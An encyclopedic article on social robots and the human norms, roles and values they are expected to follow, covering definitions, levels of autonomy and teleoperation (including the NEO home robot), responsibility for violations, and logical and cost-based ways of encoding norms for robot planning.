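# Social robots that follow human norms: autonomy, cooperation, refusal, and the recognition of roles and values

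## What is a social robot, and what are norms, roles and values?

A social robot is a physical robot that makes at least some of its own decisions and interacts with people by behaving as they expect. Schools, hospitals, care homes, hotels and private households have all tried them, mostly as tutors, companions and helpers. People would expect a robotic butler, for example, to be reliable, to anticipate what the household wants and, most of all, to be discreet. If it carries the drinks without spilling them but repeats the host's private remarks to the guests, it fails as a butler even though it works perfectly well as a robot.

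Christoph Bartneck of Eindhoven and Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University used the butler example in a 2004 framework for designing social robots. Under their definition, which became influential, a social robot is at least partly autonomous, and when it deals and communicates with people it keeps to the norms of behaviour that those people expect.

A social robot needs a body, so an animated character on a screen does not count. A machine with a screen for a face does count if it has motors and sensors and uses them.

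A social robot also has to decide some things for itself, which rules out a machine that a person steers by remote control throughout. *Shaping Human-Robot Interaction*, a workshop text by Bartneck and Forlizzi from the same year, explains why autonomy matters so much. People perceive autonomous actions as intentional, and they usually credit only living beings with intentions. They therefore see a product that acts by itself as a social actor, and it has to fit in with their "norms, rules and regulations". The text gives the example of the Pod, an early Toyota prototype of a car that expresses emotions, and asks whether it would be appropriate for such a car to show schadenfreude as it passes a broken-down car on the highway.

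Bartneck and Forlizzi treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They put Furby, a toy that leaves all the work of interacting to the person, at one end of the scale. Robots that work with older people to help them stay independent at home are further along, as is Kismet, a research robot that gives simple social responses. A fully reciprocal social robot, which contributes its share to a relationship, is at the far end.

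The definition also requires the robot to interact with humans. A robot that communicated only with other robots would not qualify, because being social, on this account, means taking part in human society. The interaction can be minimal, and a robot that hands tools to an astronaut on a space station might hardly communicate and still be social. Bartneck and Forlizzi thought cooperation likely but did not require it, and they counted a robot competing with a person in a game as behaving socially.

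Society supplies the values, norms and standards that a robot has to meet, and it attaches particular rules to particular roles. Norms differ between countries and can differ between households on the same street, so the same robot may be polite in one place and rude in another. A manufacturer can therefore make a robot polite only by the norms of particular people.

### Other ways to draw the line

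Robots looked social long before anyone wanted them to follow norms. The history in *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002) starts with two robotic tortoises that William Grey Walter built in the late 1940s. Each carried a headlamp and steered towards light, so the pair seemed to dance around each other, although neither recognised the other or sent it messages. Later researchers built swarms modelled on ants, in which no individual matters. Fong and colleagues contrast these swarms with the societies of many mammals, whose members form relationships and alliances and often follow norms and conventions.

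For robots of this more individual kind, they quote a definition by Dautenhahn and Aude Billard, which describes social robots as embodied agents in a mixed group, "a society of robots or humans". These agents recognise one another, interact, interpret the world through their own experience, and communicate with and learn from each other. Unlike the 2004 definition, this one includes societies made up entirely of robots and does not mention norms.

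Fong and colleagues themselves preferred the term "socially interactive robots", for which they gave a list of human social characteristics:

- expressing or perceiving emotions
- communicating in high-level dialogue
- learning or recognising models of other agents
- establishing and maintaining relationships
- using natural cues such as gaze and gesture
- showing a distinctive personality
- possibly learning social skills

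Their survey mentions norms further down, as something that engineers build into certain robots so that they can do jobs in places where people live and work. The survey acknowledges that its whole list rests on the assumption that humans prefer to interact with machines the way they interact with other people.

In *Designing Sociable Robots* (2002), Cynthia Breazeal, the roboticist who built Kismet, cited more than 70 studies in which people applied a wide range of social rules to interactive desktop software rather than treating it as a mere tool. These studies are good evidence that people apply social rules to machines, but weaker evidence that they prefer to. Because desktop software has no body, the studies also could not test norms about physical behavior, such as how close to stand to someone.

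Breazeal's own term was "sociable robots", meaning autonomous robots that interact with, communicate with and learn from people in familiar human terms. In her scheme, as Fong and colleagues report it, a *socially evocative* robot merely draws out the feelings people have when nurturing something. A robot with a *social interface* uses human-like cues but has only a shallow model of social life. A *socially receptive* robot is passive but can learn from people, for instance by imitation. Only a *sociable* robot seeks people out to satisfy social aims of its own, such as drives or emotions. The butler can be discreet without having such aims, so it does not need to be sociable in this sense.

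Frank Hegel and colleagues (2009) instead defined a social robot as a robot plus a social interface, meaning all the features that lead an observer to judge the robot a social partner. This definition depends mainly on the observer's judgement and hardly on the robot's inner workings.

These definitions classify some real machines differently. A faceless hospital cart that waits for people to leave the lift before it rolls in has almost none of the characteristics on Fong and colleagues' list. It is a reasonable candidate under Bartneck and Forlizzi's definition, provided that waiting visibly at a door counts as communicating. A big-eyed, chatty robot that interrupts everyone has several of the listed characteristics, and an observer might well take it for an annoying social partner, but it breaks a norm that nearly everybody expects it to follow.

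Victor Kaptelinin and Kevin Dalli (2025) argue that people come to experience a robot as social through the whole situation in which they meet it: whether they share a goal with it, how they work together, where they are, and whether the outcome matters to them personally. They call this process *contextual framing*. They accept that a human-like face or a friendly voice can influence how the situation develops, but they reject the idea that design alone makes a robot social.

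An earlier version of this idea comes from Morana Alač, who observed a robot in a classroom. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* summarises her conclusion that a robot's sociality emerges from how people touch it, approach it and talk about it, even while it remains a "thing". The article then examines which features of the robot's own behaviour lead people to see it as social, a question Alač's approach leaves open.

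The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kaptelinin and Dalli explain why people experience a robot as a partner, whereas Bartneck and Forlizzi's 2004 definition specifies how a robot has to behave among people. A robot could satisfy either account without satisfying the other. The behavioural definition has the practical advantage that someone can check it by asking the people concerned what they expect and then watching what the robot does. But this check requires a clear idea of what a norm is, which the definition assumes without explaining.

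### What makes something a norm

The definition of a norm that fits robots best comes from *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019). A norm is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, some action in some context, provided that enough members of the community in fact follow it (*prevalence*) and enough of them demand that the others follow it (*normative demand*).

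Their example is a coffee shop. Many customers take milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do, so this is only a widespread preference. Getting in line to order is a norm, because people expect it of one another. The difference shows only in how people react when somebody skips the line, so a robot that merely counted what customers do would find both habits common and could not tell them apart.

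Punishment is a sign of a norm but not part of the definition. People often criticise or punish violations, but Malle and colleagues point out that a community might maintain a norm without ever having had to punish anyone. They also distinguish the existence of a norm from an individual's compliance with it. In their sense, an agent complies only if it knows that the community follows and demands the behaviour, and tries to follow the instruction for that reason. A robot that stops at the back of a queue only because its collision sensor halted it has not complied with the queueing norm, even if it appears to have.

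Both conditions come in degrees. In early research for the paper, people stated the norms that applied to various everyday scenes. Prevalence among the eight leading norms ranged from 94% to 21%. The paper reports these figures as agreement rates, so they seem to reflect how many people named a norm, which is only a rough stand-in for how many obey it. Normative demand also varies, and English has terms for its different strengths, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". People largely agreed on how to order such terms by strength.

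The prevalence of a norm and the demand for it usually rise and fall together, since people tend to obey what others insist on. But when a community is changing its ways, strong demand can linger after many people have stopped complying. People may also benefit from a rule and follow it for that reason, even though nobody presses it very hard. A robot therefore needs to estimate both prevalence and demand. If it went by prevalence alone, it would pick up every common habit, including bad ones. Relying only on demand might lead it to hold people to rules that most of them have dropped.

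The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow social norms because of their expectations. Someone is willing to follow a norm only if she believes that others will follow it and that they think she ought to as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, for beliefs and behaviour to agree, people must prefer to conform if others do, and must also believe that others will. A customer who waits in line may dislike queuing, and if everyone else begins to crowd the counter, she will probably crowd it too.

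Bicchieri's two kinds of belief correspond to prevalence and demand, except that prevalence and demand are facts about the community, while people's beliefs about them can be wrong. Malle and colleagues also note that a person's idea of how many others obey a norm is not necessarily accurate. This matters for a robot because Bartneck and Forlizzi's definition depends on what people *expect*, and a robot with perfect statistics on what people do could still surprise them.

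Norms are also distinct from laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as informal rules. Some also appear in law, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, but a norm can shape behaviour without being written down. One of the entry's examples is how close to stand to someone during a conversation. Much of what people expect from a robot is similarly unwritten, so the butler that repeats its host's remarks may well have broken no law.

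### Roles and values

Norms rarely apply to everyone equally. The same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rules about what is allowed, required or forbidden "for various members in different situations", and these differences between members depend largely on role. A *role* is a social position, such as nurse, patient, guest or butler, with its own duties, permissions and authority. A nurse may ask a patient about his bowels, but a visitor at the next bed may not. A butler may walk into the kitchen unannounced but does not sit down to dinner with the guests.

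Malle and colleagues list the elements of a *context* as the place, the time of day, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. A robot that knows it is the butler, for example, still has to work out which person in the hall is the host. In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) object that researchers use "social context" in varied ways, which makes it hard to connect one study with another. In discussing norms, the useful meaning of context is the features of a situation, including roles, that determine which norms apply.

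*Values* are broader than norms. A value, such as fairness, freedom or dignity (examples from Malle and colleagues), bears on many kinds of action across many contexts, whereas a norm is an instruction for a particular context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms that people mentioned applied to only one of the contexts. This was initial research, and the figure presumably depends on how finely people worded their answers, since "be quiet in the library" could be counted as a different norm from "be quiet". Even so, one would expect a value such as dignity to apply in more than one scene.

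Because values apply more broadly than norms, people use them to justify norms and sometimes to set norms aside. The butler's discretion is a norm of service, justified largely by the value of privacy. Suppose a guest collapses and a paramedic asks what he has been drinking. A butler that had learned only the norm would say nothing. Most people would want it to answer, because the guest's life matters more than his privacy, and they would not consider it rude for answering.

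## How much autonomy does following a norm require?

Bartneck and Forlizzi do not count fully remote-controlled robots as social robots, because such a robot decides nothing and is only an extension of its operator. If it bows to a guest, the operator is bowing through a machine and deserves any credit for the courtesy.

The argument is convincing for a robot that a person steers all the time, but many robots need a person only for some of their abilities. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams discuss one such robot, SnackBot, in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*. SnackBot delivered snacks to people over several months. It controlled its own movement, while a human operator chose its destinations, moved its head and mouth, and picked its words, mostly from prepared scripts. The operator therefore decided whether SnackBot asked someone to step out of the way, but if it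 passed that person at a polite distance, it did so by itself.

The argument therefore makes more sense when applied to one norm at a time, by asking who makes the decision that the norm governs. For example, a robotic butler might grip glasses and cross a crowded hall unaided while an operator chose everything it said. Any discretion it showed in conversation would then be the operator's.

An operator responds to the situation in front of the robot, whereas a programmer decides things in advance, without seeing it. A programmed robot has to detect the circumstances itself, and it can misjudge them in ways its programmer never intended. The programmer's advance decisions therefore don't make the robot an extension of the programmer.

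### Sharing the work between person and robot

Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published the best-known framework for describing such mixtures in 2014. They define a robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can sense its environment, plan, and act towards a goal without external control. For each of these three functions, they ask whether the human, the robot or both perform it. The answers give a scale of ten levels, from manual work to full autonomy. Here are five of them, applied to the task of bringing a guest a drink:

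| Level | Senses | Plans | Acts | Bringing the drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | both | human | both | An operator watches through the cameras, picks out the guest and steers, while the robot helps with the grip |
| Batch processing | both | human | robot | A person plans the delivery in advance and the robot carries it out |
| Shared control with robot initiative | both | both | robot | The robot does the whole job but asks a person for help if it gets stuck |
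| Supervisory control | both | robot | robot | The robot does the whole job while a person watches and can override it |
| Full autonomy | robot | robot | robot | The robot finds the guest and delivers the drink without any human help |

Suppose the guest is having a private conversation when the drink arrives, and it would be polite to wait. Under teleoperation, the operator can notice this and wait. Under batch processing, there may be nobody to make that decision, because the person made the plan before the conversation began. A robot that asks for help when it gets stuck will probably ask about a locked door, but it won't ask about the conversation unless it can already tell that interrupting would be a problem. To follow this norm by itself, the robot needs control over its plan when the relevant facts become available. Other norms require much less autonomy. A robot could avoid bumping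 into people even if an operator did nearly everything else.

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a real system that performs a similar kitchen task at three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user steers the robot and selects objects with eye movements, and commands individual actions through EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the middle level, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there. At the highest level, the user selects a food or drink and the robot does the rest. The user both operates the robot and is served by it, and may want it to be an extension of themselves. If the robot took the last slice of cake, anyone else at the table could reasonably blame the user.

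Such a scale can also hide important differences. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* criticises Beer and colleagues, among others, for reducing autonomy to the amount of human involvement. People who hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot, for example, may dislike losing control or find its apparent intelligence threatening, and these explanations call for different remedies. But the amount of human involvement does matter to people who work alongside a robot. According to *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a robot's autonomy partly determines whether workers operate it as equipment or cooperate with it as a coworker.

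### Experiments with a hidden operator

In a Wizard of Oz study, a person, usually the experimenter and often out of sight, controls some or all of what a robot perceives, says and does. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) reviewed 70 studies, published between January 2019 and July 2023, of robots that help people through social interaction. The robots worked entirely on their own in 68.6% of the studies and shared the work with a human in 17.1%. Humans handled everything in the remaining 14.3%.

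The share of human-run studies is probably higher in the field as a whole, because the search terms favoured papers that mentioned machine learning or artificial intelligence. A robot counts as "fully autonomous" if it needs no human help during the interaction, even if it can't respond to the user. In one study, the robot spoke from a fixed script regardless of what the user did, so it could thank someone for help they hadn't given.

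Humans handled the robot's vision in 24.3% of the studies and its hearing in 17.1%. When humans handled the hearing, speech recognition was effectively perfect, which Maure and Bruno judged far better than the automatic systems in those studies. None of the robots that spoke autonomously could hold an open-ended conversation. The review mostly predates robots that use large language models, so its findings about speech became dated quickly.

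A Wizard of Oz study might find that patients consider a robot tactful when it waits for a pause in the conversation before reminding them to take a pill. That result would show that people appreciate the timing, but not that any robot can detect the pause or tell it apart from the silence of somebody who is upset. Patients might also trust a real robot less than the study suggests, because it could make errors that a human operator, even a slow or bored one, probably wouldn't, such as mistaking the television for the patient.

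Maure and Bruno report that many researchers even deny that these studies involve any real interaction between humans and robots. In their view, two humans interact through a robot, which is Bartneck and Forlizzi's argument applied to research methods. Others object that it is unethical to deceive participants and to make the operator deceive them. The method can still show which manners people want from a robot before anyone has built one. Removing the operator does not by itself make a study realistic. Four in five of the reviewed studies paired a single person with a robot, and about two-thirds lasted only one session, conditions that are less demanding than those in a household.

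### Who controls the humanoids now on sale?

The clearest example outside the laboratory is NEO, a humanoid household robot. Its maker, 1X, has sold early access for $20,000, with the first deliveries to homes due in 2026. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot in October 2025, a remote operator watching through its cameras had to help with every task, according to DroneXL (2025). In *first humanoid home robot*, the computer scientist Dave Touretzky (2025) described using operators as an interim strategy until 1X had gathered enough training data.

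1X has since announced that NEO can generate and execute its own actions across "countless scenarios". Other accounts from 2026 are more modest. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reported in February that NEO still needed help. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reported in July that NEO's hands had touch sensors and force control but still needed reliable autonomy before the robot could manage everyday chores. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported that NEO was on sale but worked under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

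The company offers scheduled remote help for tasks that NEO cannot yet do alone. NEO may well do some things by itself, but according to OODA Loop, the company has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous at launch.

Promotional videos are little help in judging how autonomous a robot is. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers on 28 October 2026, looking for statements about autonomy in the videos or on the makers' own pages. Three videos, all from the company Figure, were labelled as showing a robot acting autonomously. One had a partial label, five had no label, and one had no captions to check. Neither a label nor its absence proves whether somebody was steering the robot.

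Figures on how many humanoids work in workplaces are better than figures on how independently they work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025. Zhou put the number working in the low thousands and said that buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, had one customer-confirmed deployment.

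When an operator takes over a robot in somebody's home, the norms involved include the household's expectations, the company's rules for its staff and the operator's own habits, which may come from another country. According to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot*, NEO's owners can require authorisation, blur people in the operator's view and set no-go zones. A no-go zone can keep the robot out of the bedroom even if the operator thinks it is proper to enter. Blurring protects privacy, but it might also prevent a considerate operator from seeing a frown and realising they should leave the room.

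Remote operation also changes what counts as discretion. A guest who assumes NEO is operating on its own may talk freely in front of it while a stranger listens, and so lose privacy even if the robot never repeats what was said. An opinion piece in The Robot Report acknowledges the privacy problem but argues that 1X should embrace remote work and sell NEO as a body that human workers control from elsewhere. 1X plans instead to use its operators' work to train the robot. If it does, NEO may keep following their manners when no operator is connected.

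### Behaving as a norm says, and following it

Even if the operators log off and NEO behaves politely on its own, it may not be following norms in the full sense. For Malle and colleagues, polite behaviour counts as compliance only if the robot tries to follow the norm *because* people follow and demand it. A robot could fall short of this and still *represent* the norm, meaning that it knows what people do and demand. For example, a café robot might keep accurate records of who queues and who complains, for its owner's benefit, but stop at the back of the line only because its map marks that spot as a parking place.

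Some people will say that no machine can comply in this sense. One argument starts from Cristiano Castelfranchi's account of social action, which Jackson and Williams describe but reject. For Castelfranchi, a social action must pursue a goal and rest on beliefs about its effects, so outward behaviour alone cannot make an action social. The sceptic adds that robots have no real beliefs or goals, only stored numbers and code that processes them, and concludes that a robot queues because of a calculation and never because people expect it to.

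The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which Castelfranchi's account does not supply. The two sides disagree about whether a planning program's goals are *real* goals.

One reply is to read "because" causally and test it. Once the café robot is told that customers now take numbered tickets and nobody minds where they stand, it will behave as before if it stopped only because of the mark on its map, but it will take a ticket if its queuing depended on its estimates of what people do and demand. Malle and colleagues propose a design with this kind of dependence, in which stronger demand gives the corresponding goal a higher priority. A sceptic can rightly answer that a thermostat responds to cold without caring about anyone's comfort, but the definition of compliance does not mention caring. It does require the agent to "know" and to "try", so anyone who thinks those words imply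 consciousness will remain unconvinced.

Arto Laitinen, a philosopher at the University of Tampere, argues that people dealing with a robot need what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating its behaviour as the product of beliefs and goals. Treating it fully as a person, however, would be a category mistake. Laitinen holds that the choice between full persons and mere things is too coarse, and that social robots form a new and vaguely bounded category about which people have genuine normative expectations. A customer who loses her place in a queue to a robot thinks it should have waited, rather than just revising her prediction of how robots behave. This view is plausible, and it explains why a robot's manners matter even if it understands nothing, but the customer's expectation does not make the robot capable of complying.

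### Social agents without beliefs

Jackson and Williams remove beliefs and goals from the requirements because an ordinary user cannot observe them. They adapt a theory of moral agency by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders and set three conditions for an agent: the agent and its environment can act on each other, the agent can change its state without a direct prompt, and its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes.

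A *social* agent can also affect someone's *face*, the public self-image that people want to protect. Face includes the wish for approval and the wish to be free from imposition. Bringing someone a snack supports their face, and asking them to move threatens it. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson expressed the weight *W* of such a threat as a sum:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how much the act imposes in that culture and situation. By this formula, SnackBot's request to step aside weighs more heavily with a stranger than with a regular customer, other things being equal. Jackson and Williams accept that nobody can measure these quantities precisely.

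Whether a robot is an agent then depends on what the observer knows about it. Someone ordering from SnackBot sees only its behaviour, and at this *user's level* the robot is a social agent. At the *architecture level*, the observer knows roughly which parts control the robot, including any human operator. A remote-controlled robot is not an agent in its own right at this level, but one that does its own computing might be. At the *developer's level*, the observer also knows the algorithms, and even a self-controlled SnackBot is not an agent, because fixed rules govern all its learning.

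The theory reconciles Bartneck and Forlizzi's view with the customer's because they judge the robot at the architecture level, while the customer judges it at the user's level. Oddly, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge, the theory also implies that a robot with a human operator may qualify more easily at the user's level than one that runs simple behaviour of its own.

The developer's level is the weakest part of the theory. Jackson and Williams concede that humans might also lack agency under a purely physical description, and they dismiss such a description as useless for their purpose. A defender of robots could ask why the developer's description should not be dismissed too.

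Their theory also does not establish that a robot follows norms, because a robot can affect face without following norms, and vice versa. If Kismet, the expressive research robot, grimaced at a visitor, it would be acting socially but rudely. A self-driving car that signals a turn on an empty road obeys a rule but, on their account, does nothing social.

### Who answers for a violation?

Jackson and Williams deliberately leave responsibility out of their theory. The levels of autonomy are more useful for questions of responsibility because they show who could have prevented the violation.

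Under remote control, the operator is responsible for a rude remark much as they would be if they had made it over the telephone. Their employer is responsible for the training and instructions, and the manufacturer for any delay or poor picture that misled the operator. Under batch processing, most of the responsibility lies with whoever made the plan. Under shared control, responsibility should depend on who made the particular decision, including a decision to refuse an instruction, but this works only if someone records who decided what. Otherwise the operator and the manufacturer can each blame the other.

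A supervisor can fairly be held responsible only for what they could see and stop in time. Someone watching ten robots at once has little chance of preventing a two-second remark. When a robot acts fully autonomously, responsibility falls on the manufacturer, the organisation that deployed it and the owner who gave it the job. The robot can apologise and change its behaviour, but it has no money to pay compensation and no reputation to lose.

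This is one reason to choose less autonomy than the technology allows. Maure and Bruno note that researchers sometimes recommend lower autonomy for tasks that require a clear chain of accountability. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of medical robots, recommends stating separately who sets the goals, who approves risky actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable, rather than giving the system a single autonomy label. A household would benefit from the same information. If a guest's private remark gets out after a dinner party, the household would first need to know whether an operator was connected to the robot that evening.

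## How can a norm be written down for a robot?

A new assistant in a care home can follow the instruction "Knock before you enter a resident's room" without further explanation, but conventional planning software cannot use it until somebody has turned it into symbols or numbers.

The traditional notation comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Its operators mark an action as required (O), forbidden (F) or permitted (P), and any one of them can define the other two. For example, an action is forbidden if the robot is required not to do it, and permitted if there is no such requirement. The simplest way to tie a norm to its circumstances is an if-then rule, *C* → *D*(*A*), which means that in context *C*, action *A* has status *D*, where *D* is O, F or P. The care-home norm becomes "closed door → O(knock)".

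### What goes wrong with "if … then"

In ordinary logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A rule written this way is therefore true if its context never arises, no matter what the rule requires. For example, in a home without a swimming pool, "if a resident is in the pool, the robot must sing" would be true.

Exceptions cause more trouble in practice. If "closed door → O(knock)" is true, then "closed door and cry for help → O(knock)" is also true, because adding a condition never makes a true if-then statement false. The designer cannot just add a second rule for emergencies, because the first one still applies. She has to write the exception into the original rule, and do the same for every exception she thinks of later.

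Malle and colleagues also cite a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In a care-home version, four statements describe one evening:

- The robot ought to visit Mr Lee at eight.
- It ought to be that, if the robot visits, it tells the night nurse it is coming.
- If the robot does not visit, it ought not to tell the nurse it is coming.
- The robot does not visit.

These statements are consistent, but in standard deontic logic the first two imply that the robot ought to tell the nurse, and the last two imply that it ought not to. The third statement is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies only when an agent has violated another duty. Robots need such norms because they will sometimes break a rule and people will expect an apology.

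Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a norm conflict as two obligations that an agent cannot meet together. They point out that in standard deontic logic a single conflict makes everything obligatory, a result logicians call *normative explosion*. Suppose the robot must enter a room to help and must also stay out. It must then both enter and stay out, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it must also set off the fire alarm. Logicians can block this result only by weakening principles that otherwise look self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

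### Demand as a number

Malle and colleagues prefer to write a norm as D(*A*, *C*), where the operator D links the action *A* directly to the context *C*. Knocking at a closed door and knocking at one after a cry for help are then separate entries, each with its own status. The drawback is that an entry for one context does not automatically apply to another. A robot with an entry for closed doors has none for closed doors at night unless somebody adds one or gives the robot a rule for borrowing from similar contexts.

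To represent how strongly people insist on a norm, Malle and colleagues let D take any value from 0 to 1, where 0 means forbidden, 0.5 optional and 1 required. Knocking at a bedroom door might be 0.95, and knocking at the door of the shared lounge 0.5. They also describe a proposal to express prevalence as a confidence interval around this number. The interval is narrow if nearly all the staff knock and wide if many of them don't.

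This is compact, but a wide interval can mean either that half the staff ignore the norm or that the robot has watched only three people at the door. More observation would help only in the second case. Averages can also mislead. If half the residents insist that the robot greet them at breakfast and the other half forbid it, the average is 0.5, the value for an optional action, although none of them considers the greeting optional.

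### From norms to plans

In Malle and colleagues' proposed design, requirements create goals, which are ranked by demand. A permission confirms a goal the robot already has. The robot does not pursue a goal if a prohibition covers any action along the way or any consequence. For example, the requirement "bring residents water at mealtimes" would send the robot to the kitchen, and the prohibition "do not enter an occupied bathroom" would keep it from taking a shortcut through one.

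Ideally, the robot would check every plan it considers against every norm it has. But with ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans, and comparing each with 200 norms takes 200 million checks. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest working in a limited setting, such as a nursing home, and starting with the requirements that apply in the current context, which are usually few. If somebody gives the robot a goal that matches none of them, it can ask for clarification. This shortcut assumes that the active requirements are safe to pursue, which they may not be. For example, "Bring water promptly" doesn't account for a freshly mopped floor.

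Ribino, Lodato and Infantino, in *Handling robot sociality*, built a small working version of a goal-based framework for a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each norm has five parts: who it applies to, the social value it serves, the condition under which it applies, the action or outcome it concerns, and whether that outcome is desirable, undesirable or indifferent. The robot's errand was to find a seat, wait its turn and talk to the clerk at a post office. It also had norms about greeting people, apologising after a collision and giving up its seat to the elderly. When an old person came in, the program inserted "stand up" into the robot's plan, although nobody had scripted that visit. The experimenters triggered such events through a graphical interface, so the scenarios tested the robot's reasoning but not its ability to notice who had come in.

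If several norms apply at once, this program combines their requirements into a single goal. That works for "say sorry" and "stand up". But if another norm required the robot to stay seated until its number was called, the goal would be both to stand and not to stand, and no plan could achieve it.

The robot also expects courtesy in return, and it lowers a counter each time it receives none. When the counter reaches zero, the robot abandons the goal of being social and all the norms that serve it. Ribino and colleagues accept that a robot whose greetings nobody returned might then stop apologising to people it bumps into. This resembles Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm on condition that others do. The design would be a poor one for a care home, where some residents cannot return a greeting.

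### Putting a price on violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz handle conflicts between norms by giving each norm a weight and looking for the set of violations with the lowest total weight. They write the norms in *linear temporal logic*, which adds the time operators "always", "at some point", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Do not talk to people while they are speaking" becomes, roughly, "always, if a person is speaking, do not talk until that person has stopped".

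A *Markov decision process* describes the robot's surroundings as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. The next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

At every time step, the robot chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm costs its weight for that step. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total

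*V* = *w*₀ + *γw*₁ + *γ*²*w*₂ + …

where *w*₀ is the combined weight of the norms it suspends at the first step, *w*₁ the combined weight at the next step, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is slightly less than 1, so later violations count for a little less.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a two-room home. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not letting people come to harm 40,000. With *γ* at 0.99, the robot made these choices:

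| Situation | Cost of its choice | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate | Wait: 2.97 | Vacuum it up: 200 |
| Broken glass could injure a person, and the robot cannot warn anyone | Vacuum it up despite the damage: 200 | Leave it for even one step: at least 5,001 |
| The same glass, but the robot can warn a person who is on the phone | Interrupt the call, then leave the glass for good: 103.96 | Vacuum it up: 200 |

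These decisions are sensible, and the robot can justify each one by naming the norms it weighed. But the last decision is sensitive to the discount factor *γ*. Exactly 100 of the 103.96 comes from leaving the room dirty for ever. If *γ* were 0.995, that part would be 200 and the total about 204, so the robot would damage itself to clean up the glass, even though nothing in the household had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced the discount so that endless violations would add up to a finite total, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether a wrong should count for less because it lies in the future.

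The method also becomes much slower as norms are added. Four norms can be kept or suspended in 16 combinations at each step, and twenty norms in more than a million.

Researchers disagree about whether temporal logic is a suitable language for norms. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) accepts that it can model what agents do over time but argues, using a new paradox about permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations, that it may not represent norms soundly. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the paradox defeats only one translation, in which "obligatory" means "always true" and "permitted" means "eventually true". They are right that this translation fails, since a robot may be permitted to sit down and never do so. Neufeld, whose dissertation is on norms for learning agents, also considers temporal logic too limited for normative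 reasoning in general, but gives a method for deriving temporal formulas from certain sets of norms.

Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid part of the problem by leaving out permissions and treating every formula as something the robot tries to make true. As a result, if a resident tells the robot it no longer has to knock, somebody has to rewrite the norm.

### The thud behind the door

An invented case shows how much such a calculation depends on its inputs. A care robot hears a thud behind a resident's closed bedroom door. Entering uninvited costs 4, and each ten seconds of delay costs 1. If the robot knocks, the resident answers "come in" within ten seconds with probability 0.6. If there is no answer, the robot goes in anyway. The expected costs are:

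- entering at once: 4
- knocking first: 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6

The robot should therefore knock. If the penalty for a ten-second delay were more than 2.4, it should enter without knocking. In general, knocking is worthwhile when the penalty for the delay is less than the probability of an answer multiplied by the penalty for entering uninvited.

Somebody has to supply those weights, and residents would disagree about them. One with brittle bones might consider ten seconds on the floor far worse than an intrusion, while another who is tired of staff walking in on her might think the opposite. The demand scale that Malle and colleagues propose is an obvious source of weights, but its results would need much interpretation. The scale can show that people insist on one norm more than another, but not that breaking the first is 200 times as bad, and the vacuum robot's weights range from 1 to 40,000.

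The robot's choice depends just as much on the probability of an answer. A thud may mean that the resident is unconscious. If the chance of an answer is only 0.2, the expected penalty for knocking first is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, and the robot should enter at once.

A careless choice of states can do even more harm. Suppose the robot may knock any number of times, and the designer has forgotten to include earlier silence in the state. The model then gives every knock a 0.6 chance of an answer, however many have already gone unanswered. By that calculation, getting an answer takes only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, knocks on average, so the robot keeps knocking while the resident lies on the floor. A human carer would take the silence as the best reason to go in.

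### Learning agents under norms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) explains why subtracting a penalty for each violation is an unreliable way to add norms. If rewards have no upper limit, some reward will always be large enough to outweigh the penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation is no better, because it raises a negative reward to zero, and a second violation adds no further penalty.

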